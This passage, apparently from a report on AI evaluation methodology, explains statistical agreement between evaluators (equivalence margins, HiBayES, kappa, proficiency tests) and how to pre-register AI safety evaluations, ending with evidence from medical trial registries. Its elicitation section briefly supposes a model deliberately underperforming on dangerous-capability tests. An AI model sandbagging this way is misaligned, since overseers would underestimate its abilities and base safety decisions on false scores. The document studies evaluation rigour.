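A small test can fail to show a significant difference between two scores even when a real difference exists. Evaluators often find no significant difference between their score and a developer's, and conclude from this that they have reproduced the result. Suppose two teams each run a model once on the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench, and it solves four for one team and eight for the other. The gap is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 25, assuming the runs are independent. The difference isn't significant because the interval includes zero, but the true gap could still be as large as 25 points.

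An equivalence test assumes that two teams' results differ by too much unless the data show otherwise. The teams first agree on a margin, the largest gap they would still call agreement. They then calculate a 90% interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin in both directions. With a margin of 3 points, the British and American maths scores pass even with the larger standard error of 0.8, because the interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.9. The difference between them is also statistically significant, so the teams probably did get slightly different results, but the difference is too small to matter if 3 points was a sensible margin. The Cybench teams would fail any margin below about 23 points.

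A team that chooses the equivalence margin after seeing the gap between two results can declare almost any two results equivalent, so the margin belongs in a pre-registered plan. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets its margin in advance when testing for changes in a model's behaviour. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model to check that the method finds no difference where none exists. Evaluation teams could use the null test with little effort by running their own pipeline twice on the same model before comparing their results with anyone else's.

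A sensible margin depends on the decision. It should be tighter for a model likely to score near a policy's threshold, where a few points can change which safeguards apply.

### Pooling results and the HiBayES method

A regulator with three different scores for one model may want a single figure, but a weighted average that favors the teams with smaller errors can understate the uncertainty. On the reading test, this average is 78.8 with a standard error of 0.2, assuming Singapore's unpublished error was 0.4 like the British one. That standard error is far too small, because no team's score is close to 78.8.

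Random-effects pooling adds the between-team variance, τ², to the square of each team's standard error, u, and gives the team a weight of 1/(τ² + u²). The weights become almost equal, the average moves to 77.8, and its standard error rises to 2.7. An interval based on this standard error is still too narrow for three teams, because τ is so uncertain.

National measurement institutes have argued over the same calculation. They regularly compare their measurements of physical quantities so that each country can accept the others' certificates. Kacker, Datla and Parr (2003), in *Statistical Interpretation of Key Comparison Reference Value and Degrees of Equivalence*, objected that random-effects pooling treats the participants as a random sample from a large population of laboratories, when they are particular institutes that someone chose. The objection also applies to AI evaluations. The three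 institutes in the pilot were well funded and met every week, so the spread of their results may be a poor guide to how much the results of a university group or a small company would vary. The average of the reading scores also has no clear meaning, because the institutes deliberately chose different prompts and the average describes the model's ability under an arbitrary mixture of three prompting strategies.

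The agent exercise of 2025 needed a more flexible method, since it involved two models, two benchmarks, many tasks and several settings. Its cybersecurity strand used HiBayES, a statistical package from the UK AI Security Institute. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe the approach. The method begins with the probability p that a model succeeds at a task, and writes its log-odds as a sum of effects:

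log(p/(1 − p)) = baseline + model effect + benchmark effect + task effect + effects of settings.

An effect of 1 on this scale would raise a success rate of 50% to 73%, or one of 90% to 96%. "Hierarchical" means that attempts are nested within tasks, and tasks within benchmarks. Each task gets its own estimate, but the method pulls it towards the benchmark's average, more strongly when the task has few attempts. This is called partial pooling, and it keeps one lucky run from being mistaken for a real ability. "Bayesian" means that the analyst starts with a probability distribution for each effect and updates it with the data. This gives a range of plausible values with probabilities attached, so a team can report the probability that a model's success rate exceeds a safety threshold, instead of reporting that an estimate of 24.9% is below a limit of 25%.

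Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical Bayesian models for tests with fewer than 20 data points, which matters because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of calculating uncertainty and reports that these models gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark. The models it compares are part of the HiBayES package, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

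Luettgau and colleagues treat two fully overlapping intervals as support for equivalence. This rule can favour weak tests, because two teams with very little data will have wide intervals that overlap almost completely. It is better to use the same method to calculate the probability that the difference between the teams' results lies within a margin fixed beforehand. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) did this for older machine learning systems.

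HiBayES could in principle estimate between-team variation directly by adding a term for the team. For the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues chose a model with terms for token limit, tools, prompt and temperature, but they list none for the institute. Such a term would also have been hard to interpret, because each institute changed different settings and a difference between two institutes could come from the setting or from the team.

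### When evaluators give verdicts

ISO 5725 covers measurements on a continuous scale, but many safety evaluations end in a verdict, such as whether an agent's behaviour was safe or whether a model crossed a threshold. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two evaluators give the same verdict, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Two evaluators who each independently passed 90% of transcripts at random would agree on about 82% of them.

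Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If A is the observed share of agreement and C is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (A − C)/(1 − C).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The example below uses two figures from the agent exercise, where one judge model disagreed with human annotators on an average of 23% of attempts and the humans passed about 40% of the English ones. Suppose the judge is more lenient and passes 55%. One hundred attempts would then divide as follows.

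| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Human fails | 19 | 41 | 60 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The observed agreement is 77%. By chance, both evaluators would pass 0.40 × 0.55 = 22% of the attempts and both would fail 0.60 × 0.45 = 27%, so the expected agreement is 49%. Kappa is (0.77 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.55, which means the observed agreement is a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

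Kappa can also mislead when one verdict is rare. Suppose two evaluators each flag five of 100 transcripts as dangerous, but only two of the flagged transcripts are the same. They agree on 94% of the transcripts, yet kappa is only 0.37. That low value is fair if the purpose is to find dangerous behaviour, but misleading if the purpose is to estimate how common it is, since both evaluators would report 5%. A report should therefore give all four counts. Kappa alone would not show that the judge in the table above missed 19 of the 60 unsafe attempts and wrongly failed four of the 40 safe ones.

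The four counts can also be used to correct the judge's pass rate. With prediction-powered inference, a team runs the judge on every transcript, has humans mark a random sample, and adjusts the judge's overall rate by the average difference between human and judge marks in the sample. In the example, this would lower the pass rate from 55% to 40%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) provides software for this, and describes statistics on raw judge scores as part of the status quo. The correction removes the bias, but a poor judge adds little precision to the human marks. If the team had 2,000 judged transcripts and 100 with human marks, the simplest version would have a standard error of 4.7 points, against 4.9 using the human marks alone.

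Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, needs many shared cases. If two institutes both judge a single model to be below a danger threshold, nobody can calculate how much of their agreement is due to chance. When most models are below the threshold, a careless evaluator will agree with a careful one most of the time. Measuring agreement on release decisions would require the same teams to judge a few dozen models, including some near the threshold.

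### Proficiency testing

Medical and chemical laboratories don't wait for a dispute to find out whether their results agree. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends every laboratory a portion of the same sample, each one measures it in its usual way, and the organiser compares the answers. A separate standard, ISO 13528, covers the design and analysis of such schemes, according to *International ring trial to validate a new method*, a study of laundry disinfection. The usual score is

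z = (x − X)/s,

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the value that the organiser has assigned to the sample, and s is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a z beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and one beyond 3 calls for an investigation. If an organiser had assigned Llama 3.1 a GSM8K score of 96 with an acceptable spread of 1 point, Singapore's first result would have had a z of about −6. The institute would have known to look for a fault without seeing anyone else's code.

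Repeating the test over time also exposes drift in a participant's results. Duewer and colleagues found that one participant's three repeats in a single round agreed very well, but its results shifted between rounds, which suggested that its procedure had changed. An AI team's results could drift in the same way if it updates its scaffold or judge model between two evaluations, and its own error bars would not show the drift.

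The assigned value is hard to set for AI evaluations because nobody can prepare a model with a known amount of hacking skill, as a chemist can prepare a sample with a known amount of silver. The organiser could use the average result of experienced teams, but that would only measure how closely other teams agree with them. Some parts of the process can be tested against a known answer. An organiser could send out a program that imitates a model and answers exactly 90% of the questions correctly, in varied wording and at varied length. Any team that reported 84% would have a fault in its parser or token limit. To test scoring, the organiser could distribute transcripts with planted violations and count how many each team finds. Neither exercise would test elicitation, where skilled teams may differ the most.

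The network's joint exercises have some features of a proficiency test, but the pilot had no assigned value, and the teams worked together instead of reporting independently. In the agent exercise, Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and data leakage and sent the transcripts to the other participants for marking. Most participants marked transcripts in different languages. Seah and colleagues report that Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English marks, which is a form of review. In a proficiency test, all four would have marked the same transcripts without seeing one another's marks.

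### How many teams a trial would need

The same mathematics can be used to calculate how many teams an experiment would need to determine whether pre-registration or external review brings teams' results closer together. An organiser would randomly assign evaluation teams to two groups, ask one group to use the remedy being tested, give every team the same model and test, and compare the spread of results in the two groups. The experiment would need many teams because standard deviations are much harder to estimate than averages.

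For n teams with normally distributed results, the logarithm of the estimated variance has a variance of about 2/(n − 1). Comparing two groups doubles that. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 1 + 4(1.96 + 0.84)²/(log R)²

teams, where R is the ratio of the two variances. If the remedy halves the standard deviation, R is 4 and each group needs 18 teams. If the remedy cuts the standard deviation by a quarter, R is 16/9 and each group needs 96.

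These figures assume negligible repeat error. If each team runs the test once and the repeat error is half the original between-team spread, halving τ reduces the total variance by a factor of only 2.5, and each group needs 39 teams. Having every team repeat the test several times and report the average would bring that number back towards 18.

The international network has ten members, far fewer than the 36 teams that even the easier trial would require. Economists and finance researchers have recruited that many teams to study their own methods, so this is feasible, but an AI trial would have to include universities and companies as well as governments. In the best case, ten teams in two groups of five could reach the same power if each team ran five separate tests. That assumes a team's effect on one test is unrelated to its effect on the others, but a team with a weak default prompt will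 probably score low on all of them.

In laboratory studies, statisticians often remove outliers before they calculate the spread. The silver study excluded laboratories whose results were consistently too high or too variable. Doing the same in an AI trial would remove the evidence the trial was meant to collect. Without Singapore's first maths score, the spread in the pilot falls from 3.4 points to 1.1, and the data no longer show the bug. The teams in the pre-registration group would also need to write their own plans. If the organiser gave them a common plan, the trial would measure the effect of standardisation rather than pre-registration.

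### Reports that other teams can compare

These methods work only if teams record and share the right information. The network, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. This document, *Best Practice*, is the most detailed international guidance and is for outside evaluators who run automated tests with existing benchmarks. Under this guidance, evaluators should record the exact model version, the company hosting it, the version of the test code, the prompts and the settings, and keep full logs of both the tested model and any judge model. They should also run several trials per question, report uncertainty, and check judge models against human marks. The glossary describes pre-registration as best practice.

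The network advises evaluators always to score answers with the same criteria and judge so that their results are comparable. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test.

Some of the document's advice would make disagreement between evaluators harder to measure. It recommends that evaluators tune their prompts on one part of a benchmark and report the score on another, so that they don't fit the prompt to the final questions. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the questions for the final score, with the caveat that the number of questions matters more than the percentage. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so this would leave 40 to 59, and the standard error of a score near 75% would roughly double to 6 points. If each team makes its own split, the teams will also have few final questions in common and lose most of the benefit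 of a paired comparison. They could avoid this by agreeing on one split.

The guidance also tells evaluators to check early results against the developer's published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This would catch faults like Singapore's. But a team that looks for bugs only when its score differs from the developer's will tend to find the errors causing the difference while missing any that affect both scores. Published results would then move closer together without becoming more accurate. Teams can limit the problem by checking a fixed sample of transcripts whatever the score, and by reporting the score before each correction, as the pilot did.

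The document excludes agent tests, red-teaming, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, which include many of the evaluations used to support safety claims. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

A companion article from the Canadian government, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, applies to evaluations more broadly. It recommends that evaluators report the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest, with confidence intervals for almost every score. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The article suggests that a second model's score of 87 might not be a real improvement, because the intervals overlap.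 That warning is reasonable for readers who have only the totals, but overlapping intervals do not settle the matter when both models answered the same questions. The standard error of the four-point gap is about 5 points if the two scores are treated as independent, and could be as low as 2 if the models are compared question by question.

Another approach is to convert results from different tests to a common scale. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, propose five bands from "unacceptable" to "excellent", with an interval for every score and a record of the evidence behind it. Bands are easy to read, but they can create disagreement where the measurements nearly match. Under one proposed rule, an unsafe-action rate of 20% or more puts a system in the lowest safety band, so two teams that measured 19% and 21% could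 publish different ratings even if the difference was not statistically significant. Raza and colleagues have yet to test the framework in practice.

For measuring disagreement, the most valuable addition to any of these formats would be the mark for each attempt at each question, with question numbers that other teams also use. Evaluators who keep their questions secret could publish these marks too, because a list showing that a model passed question 17 and failed question 18 reveals nothing about the questions to someone who has never seen them. Another team with access to the same private test could use the list to make a full paired comparison.

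## How an AI evaluation is pre-registered

Pre-registration limits a team's freedom to test a model many times and publish only the result it prefers.

### What picking a run does to a score

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and its developer wants to report a rate below a limit of 7%. On 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or 2.1 percentage points. The limit is therefore 1.41 standard errors below the true rate, and under the normal approximation a single run falls below it about 7.9% of the time. With ten independent runs, the chance that at least one does so is

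1 − (1 − 0.079)^10 ≈ 56%.

The lowest of the ten runs would average about 6.7%. If the developer pooled all 2,000 answers instead, the chance of a rate below 7% would be less than 1 in 100,000.

The wording of the limit also matters, because 7% of 200 is exactly 14. By the exact binomial calculation, the best of ten runs passes 62% of the time if 14 harmful answers count as a pass, and 44% of the time if the maximum is 13.

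Critics can also gain from selection, since a high rate attracts more attention. The highest of ten runs would average about 13.3%. A developer and a critic could therefore run identical tests on the same model and publish real results almost seven percentage points apart.

The calculation assumes that every answer has the same independent 10% chance of being harmful. If the model always refuses some prompts and always answers others, reruns of the same prompts will vary less. Teams can also change the wording, settings or scoring between runs, which may shift the result much more than chance does.

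Vaccaro's anchoring experiment shows how far such changes can move a result. Vaccaro combined nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) with three sets of background instructions, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 set-ups. The outcome was an index that is near 0 when the anchor has no effect, positive when estimates move towards it and negative when they move away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' scores ranged from well below 0 to above 1.

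That range overstates what a researcher studying one model could do, because the nine models may really differ in how strongly they anchor. Still, the researcher could choose from 270 set-ups for each model. Vaccaro also describes how a researcher could mislead readers who look for robustness checks by picking three models from different families that happen to agree, leaving out the rest, and presenting the agreement as evidence that the effect is general.

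Safety scores can also depend on the choice of scoring method. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used a judge model to score 60,112 responses from six leading models on four safety benchmarks. Replacing the judge with a simple program that looks for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. A team that had not committed to one scoring method could have kept whichever gave the answer it preferred.

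### The six phases of PREP-Eval

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, gives the most detailed procedure for registering an AI evaluation. They modelled it on a standard 1990s procedure for data-mining projects and added pre-registration from the experimental sciences. It has six phases, with registrations at the end of the third and sixth.

In phase 1, the team writes down why it is running the evaluation, exactly what it will test, how precise the answer has to be, and what could go wrong. In phase 2, the design phase, the team surveys the available tests, justifies its choice on grounds other than popularity, and specifies the analysis. In phase 3, it turns these decisions into a project plan, circulates the plan for comment, and files it in a time-stamped repository. This first registration, step 3.2, can be public or private, and the team may leave out sensitive details.

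The team then sets up the test, tries it on a small scale and collects the data (phase 4), analyses the data (phase 5), and draws conclusions (phase 6). At step 6.4, the second registration, the team files a final report alongside the original plan so that readers can compare the two. Carro and colleagues accept departures from the plan as long as the team explains each one at this step.

In one of their worked examples, Carro and colleagues applied the protocol to an earlier project that searched for prompts to make GPT-3, an old OpenAI model, produce obviously false statements. The project aimed to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to more than 70% with a reasonably diverse set of prompts. Filling in the success criteria showed that the project had no measure of diversity, so nobody could have told whether it met that half of its goal. Carro and colleagues drew five of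 their six examples from existing studies and made up the sixth. The examples show that the protocol fits many kinds of evaluation, but not that teams who use it get more reliable results.

The order of the steps in phase 5 weakens the protocol. The team explores the data, and may adjust its analysis in response, before it runs the planned analysis. Someone who dislikes the first results could change the method and record a plausible reason. If the team ran the planned analysis first, with code written before data collection, readers would get the result of the pre-registered analysis whatever the team did next.

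Writers on AI evaluation disagree about how early a team should register. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes a check for whether the developers of a test registered its design before they built it. Carro and colleagues put registration before data collection, by which time the test may already exist. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets the deadline before any deployment decision, which would still let a team see results before it registers. Registering before the test is built also guards against choosing questions that a particular model finds easy or hard.

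Carro and colleagues don't recommend their protocol for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work or routine tests with settled methods. They also consider it a poor fit for uplift studies, which can borrow established designs from psychology.

### What goes into the plan

Vaccaro's template is narrower than PREP-Eval and more specific about the settings that can change a result. Researchers who use it list the exact version of each model, the date of access, the temperature, the limits on text and time, and the number of retries, and they copy every prompt word for word. If another model will score the answers, they also fix its version and instructions and decide how to handle disagreements between judges.

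A researcher could exclude refusals and garbled answers, try again, or count them as a separate kind of response, and each choice can change the score. The template requires the researcher to choose in advance, and to specify the main outcome, the statistical test and the result that would count as support for the hypothesis. Analyses specified in advance are confirmatory. The researcher may run others but must label them exploratory, meaning that they suggest ideas for a later test.

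Vaccaro also requires a history of pilot tests, including how many prompts the researcher tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Trying many prompts is legitimate, but readers should know how many the researcher tried before choosing the registered one.

Some choices depend on what the pilot shows, so the template allows staged plans with rules written beforehand. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher gives the model 500 more tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switches to a reserve set of harder questions if it is above 90%. To show that a finding holds across several models or prompts, a researcher lists them all in advance and reports the result for each.

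The pre-registration of a safety test must also state the smallest rate of harm that the test should be able to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* lists this alongside the categories of harm, the sampling method and the decision rule. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests, a tester needs about 3,000 independent requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A team that registered this rate could not later present 200 harmless answers as proof that such failures don't occur.

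### A sample registration for a refusal test

The following plan is for an imaginary model and uses the 7% limit from the earlier calculation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model give harmful answers to fewer than 7% of direct requests? The test covers single messages in English, and does not cover determined attacks. |
| Model | Model M, version of 3 November, through the developer's programming interface. If the version changes during the test, we stop and report this. |
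| Requests | 1,000, drawn at random from a bank of 3,000. The bank and the program that draws them accompany this plan. |
| Settings | No background instructions, temperature 1, at most 2,000 tokens, one answer per request. |
| Failed requests | We retry connection errors up to three times and never retry because of content. A request that still has no answer counts as harmful. |
| Scoring | Judge model J, with the attached instructions. Two people check every answer that J marks harmful and 200 random others. If they find a harmful answer among the 200, they mark all 1,000. Human marks override J's. |
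| Pilot history | We tried three sets of judge instructions on 150 old answers from another model and kept the set that agreed best with human marks. |
| Decision rule | 54 or fewer harmful answers: below the limit. 86 or more: above it. Anything between: inconclusive. |
| Exploratory analysis | Rates by topic. |
| Reporting | We will report every run, including abandoned ones, and date and explain every change to this plan. |
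| Declaration | Nobody on the team has sent requests from the bank to Model M or seen results from anyone who has. |

The numbers in the decision rule come from a 95% confidence interval. With 54 harmful answers out of 1,000, the upper end of the interval is just under 7%, and with 86 the lower end is just over it. A model with a true rate of 5% would pass about three times in four, and one with a true rate of 10% would pass about once in ten million runs. The larger sample therefore provides much of the protection against selection, because even ten attempts would almost never produce a false pass. The rest of the plan prevents other ways of getting one, such as switching judges or discarding inconvenient answers.

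Pre-registered plans often need changes. Gringras registered a set of questions meant to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and then realised that the questions did not test a safety property. Gringras filed an addendum with a different benchmark and kept the original questions as a comparison. After seeing later results, Gringras designed a further experiment on question format. Its design was fixed before it ran, but Gringras labelled it exploratory because the idea had come from the data. Readers can therefore judge the planned and unplanned parts differently.

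The plan also set an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. Two of the three scaffolds in the study lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was within the margin.

Registration did not rule out favouritism in the test software, which Gringras built mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. The largest scaffold effect remained when Gringras excluded that model, but the software could still contain subtler favouritism. Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built using another model.

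### Registering a plan in confidence

Some plans are dangerous to publish, such as a list of questions about making a pathogen. Others would stop working if published, because a developer could train its model on the test. The British government's AI Security Institute describes this problem in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). It wants companies to trust its results without learning its full testing methods.

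The Open Science Framework and AsPredicted, two widely used registries, reliably time-stamp a plan and let its author keep it private (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023, *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, accepts private registration. Developers can earn full credit for stating whether they registered their interpretation publicly or with a credible third party.

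A team can keep its plan private until release by publishing only the plan's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single comma gives an entirely different result. When the team later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the published one. Someone who already knew most of the plan could work out the rest by hashing guesses, for example by trying every threshold from 1% to 100%, so the team should add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

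| Method | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Private deposit in a registry | The plan existed on that date | Whether the author will ever release it |
| Deposit with an embargo | The plan existed on that date, and will become public on another | How to protect details that stay dangerous after the embargo |
| Published hash | The released plan is the one the team had when it published the hash | Whether the team will release the plan, and how many others it hashed |
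| Deposit with a trusted reviewer | The plan existed, and the reviewer can vouch for its contents | Whether the public should trust the reviewer |

None of the four methods proves that the team had not already run the test. The first and third also let a team seal ten plans, run all ten and open only the one that worked, which brings back the best-of-ten problem. A registry could prevent this by publishing a number and a date for every sealed plan, so that outsiders could count those that never led to a report. For dangerous material, the best combination is probably a public hash and a full copy held by a reviewer with security clearance. Carro and colleagues leave open who should receive such plans and how to handle hazardous information in them.

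### Objections to registering AI tests

Some economists see no point in registering AI experiments because they cost so little. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) studied language models as stand-ins for people in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. In a passage that Vaccaro quotes, they wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. In their view, registration makes sense for expensive experiments, which discourage people from searching for a favourable result.

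Vaccaro concludes the opposite, that something else must limit the search when cost no longer does. Researchers who pool published studies can also reanalyse the literature almost for free, and registering such reviews is now widely endorsed.

The disagreement is partly about what the experiment is for. Horton and colleagues treat simulations, much like economic theory, as a way to find ideas, and expect researchers to confirm the results with real people. A false lead then does little harm, because researchers will catch it in the human study. A safety evaluation often has no such second stage before release, so the score has to serve as the evidence. Cheap reruns help when anyone can use the model and the test, but not when outsiders have access to neither.

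Another worry is that researchers will run the test before registering it. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie about the pilot history, but argues that a signed declaration makes the lie riskier. Carro and colleagues point to a better safeguard, which is to let an outside reviewer demand changes to the plan. If the reviewer requires even a small change, an experiment that the team has already run will no longer match the plan.

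Access dates can also help show that a plan was not fitted to the results, because an outside team that files its plan before it gets access to the model cannot have seen any. The AI Security Institute designs its tests, has them reviewed and drafts its reports before it starts setting up the model. Developers have no comparable date, because they test their own models throughout training. They could instead have someone else write new test questions after the plan is on file.

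Any single set-up is also somewhat arbitrary. A plan might specify one prompt when a hundred others would have been just as reasonable, and the result might hold only for that prompt. Vaccaro proposes registering a range of set-ups and a rule for combining their results, such as taking the average or the worst case. Gringras similarly planned an analysis of 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unreadable answers. A worst-case rule needs care because the highest of ten noisy results will usually exceed the true value, as the critic's 13.3% did. Repeating the worst set-up on fresh questions would correct this.

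Open code helps protect an evaluation against luck but not against a favourable set-up, though machine-learning researchers often regard it as enough because anyone can rerun the test. If a developer published the luckiest of ten runs, a rerun would usually give a result near 10% and reveal the problem. But a judge model that fails to flag certain harmful answers will probably miss them again, so the rerun will reproduce the developer's number. Vaccaro adds that published code contains only the version the researcher kept, and that reviewers with deadlines seldom try the alternatives.

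Vaccaro also answers two concerns about scientific style. Researchers who prefer estimates or predictions to significance tests can register those instead. Researchers can still report surprising discoveries if they label them exploratory and, ideally, confirm them in a second, registered study.

### When the test has to adapt to the model

In safety work, a fixed plan can do harm because evaluators who test for a dangerous ability want to know the most that a model can do, and they seldom know beforehand which prompts or tools will bring it out. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, notes that people have sometimes discovered a model's hidden abilities long after its release.

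Suppose a team registers a prompt that worked well for last year's models, and a new model solves 20% of the hacking tasks with it. Five other teams follow the plan exactly and get between 18% and 22%, so the result is reproducible in the sense that matters to most scientists. Then an attacker spends a weekend adjusting the prompt and the tools, and the model solves 45%. Pre-registration made the teams' results consistent, but those results badly understate the danger. A developer who wants a low score might even welcome a strict plan with a weak prompt.

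In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe adequate elicitation as an assumption behind any claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They want regulators to require developers to state such assumptions openly and defend them to outside experts, and they argue that development should stop if the defence fails.

Trying many methods is more legitimate here than in the refusal test, where a developer who reports only the lowest of ten harmful-answer rates is hiding the other nine. An evaluator who tries several prompts to find the most effective one is doing what an attacker would do. If one prompt reliably gets the model to complete a task, it doesn't matter that the others failed.

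An evaluator who tries many prompts can still overestimate the model by luck. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 30% with every prompt. Each score has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so if the scores were independent, the highest would average about 42%, enough to cross a 40% danger threshold by chance. In practice the exaggeration is smaller, because different prompts' scores on the same tasks tend to rise and fall together. Scoring the winning prompt on tasks held back from the prompt search, as the AI Security Institute does, removes the exaggeration.

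The institute also pre-registers its evaluations in a way that leaves room for tuning. Before it receives a model, it writes down the background, the tasks, the scoring, the planned analysis and the kinds of claims it expects to make. It also registers a protocol for elicitation, but leaves out the final prompts and settings, which its staff work out once they have the model. Research directors and outside advisers review these documents. The institute describes this as an internal process and does not mention publishing the documents, so outsiders have little to compare the final report with.

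Hofman and colleagues offer a structure that could make the tuning easier to check. They designed it for models that predict an outcome, such as which teenagers are depressed. Researchers register once before training, when they fix the question, the data and the measure of success, and again before the final test, when they fix the finished model and report any changes. For elicitation, the first registration would come before anyone tunes a prompt, and the second would lock the best prompt before the team opens the reserved tasks. When six doctoral students tried the original form, several listed options and had to be reminded to choose one. Someone outside the team should probably check that the first registration commits to specific choices.

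That first document could specify how the search will be run without specifying its outcome. It could list the techniques to try, the tools available, the hours and computing budget, and the tasks for tuning. It also needs a stopping rule, because a budget alone could end the search while the score was still rising. For example, a team might commit to 80 hours of work, and to continuing for as long as the most recent 20 hours had raised the score by more than three points. The final report should include the log of failed attempts, since readers can't judge a claim that a model lacks an ability without knowing how hard the team looked for it.

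The plan could treat late changes differently depending on whether they raise or lower the score. If someone thinks of a better method late in the process, the team would use it and count a higher score on reserved tasks as evidence of danger. A lower score after a late change would not replace the registered result. This rule allows some false alarms so that fewer dangers are missed, which seems right when the harm could be severe.

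Time pressure makes pre-registration harder. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme with three levels of testing. The lightest takes a few days and relies on automated tests, and worrying or surprising results lead to longer work by experts. A plan can specify in advance which results trigger that work. But a light test with weak elicitation may miss a problem, and then the deeper test never happens. The institute considers it an open question whether the lighter levels are reliable. Registering a deeper test for a few randomly chosen areas, regardless of the light test's result, would show how often light tests miss problems.

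How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the threat. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify their elicitation by having better access than any attacker, including access to a version of the model without safety training. If they still can't elicit a dangerous capability, an attacker with less access probably can't either. For a model that might cause harm on its own, there is no human attacker to compare with, so evaluators would need to get close to the model's true limit, and the model might underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to justify assuming that evaluators have come close enough in that case, and a longer or stricter plan would not solve the problem.

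Where elicitation matters, evaluators could publish two scores. The first would come from a fixed set-up that other teams can copy, and would suit comparisons between teams and between models. The second would be the highest score the team found and then confirmed on reserved tasks. The second score will vary more between teams, because some people are better at elicitation. In decisions about danger, the highest confirmed score should count for more than the average, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

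## What pre-registration has changed where it has been tried

Medicine and psychology have used registration long enough for researchers to compare registered studies with unregistered ones. Most of these comparisons count positive results, those that support the hypothesis or show that a treatment works. If teams pick favourable outcomes after seeing their data, registration should make positive results rarer.

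### Heart trials before and after the registry

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials with results published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Every team in the later group had registered its trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, before publishing, and no team in the earlier group had.

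The rate may have fallen because researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their main outcome afterward, between 12 and 14 of the 25 (48% to 56%) could have announced a success, almost the same rate as before 2000. In 7 of the 30 earlier papers, the researchers had not specified a main outcome.

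Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations. Later trials were no more likely to compare the treatment with an existing drug, which would have made a benefit harder to show. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. They do not claim that registration caused the fall. Their sample had no unregistered trials from the later period, and no registered ones from the earlier period, to compare.

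Another weakness is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry existed before publication, even if the trial had already begun. They list start dates before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, for 18 of the 25 later trials. Those teams may still have fixed their main outcome before seeing any results, but a registry entry made partway through a trial can't prove it.

Other medical comparisons have given mixed results. Wiseman and Watt's *Study preregistration* (2026) cites one that found no difference between registered and unregistered trials, and two that found larger effects in unregistered trials.

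### Switched outcomes in medical journals

A registered plan does little good if nobody compares it with the published report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed reporting rules that require authors to declare any change to their planned outcomes.

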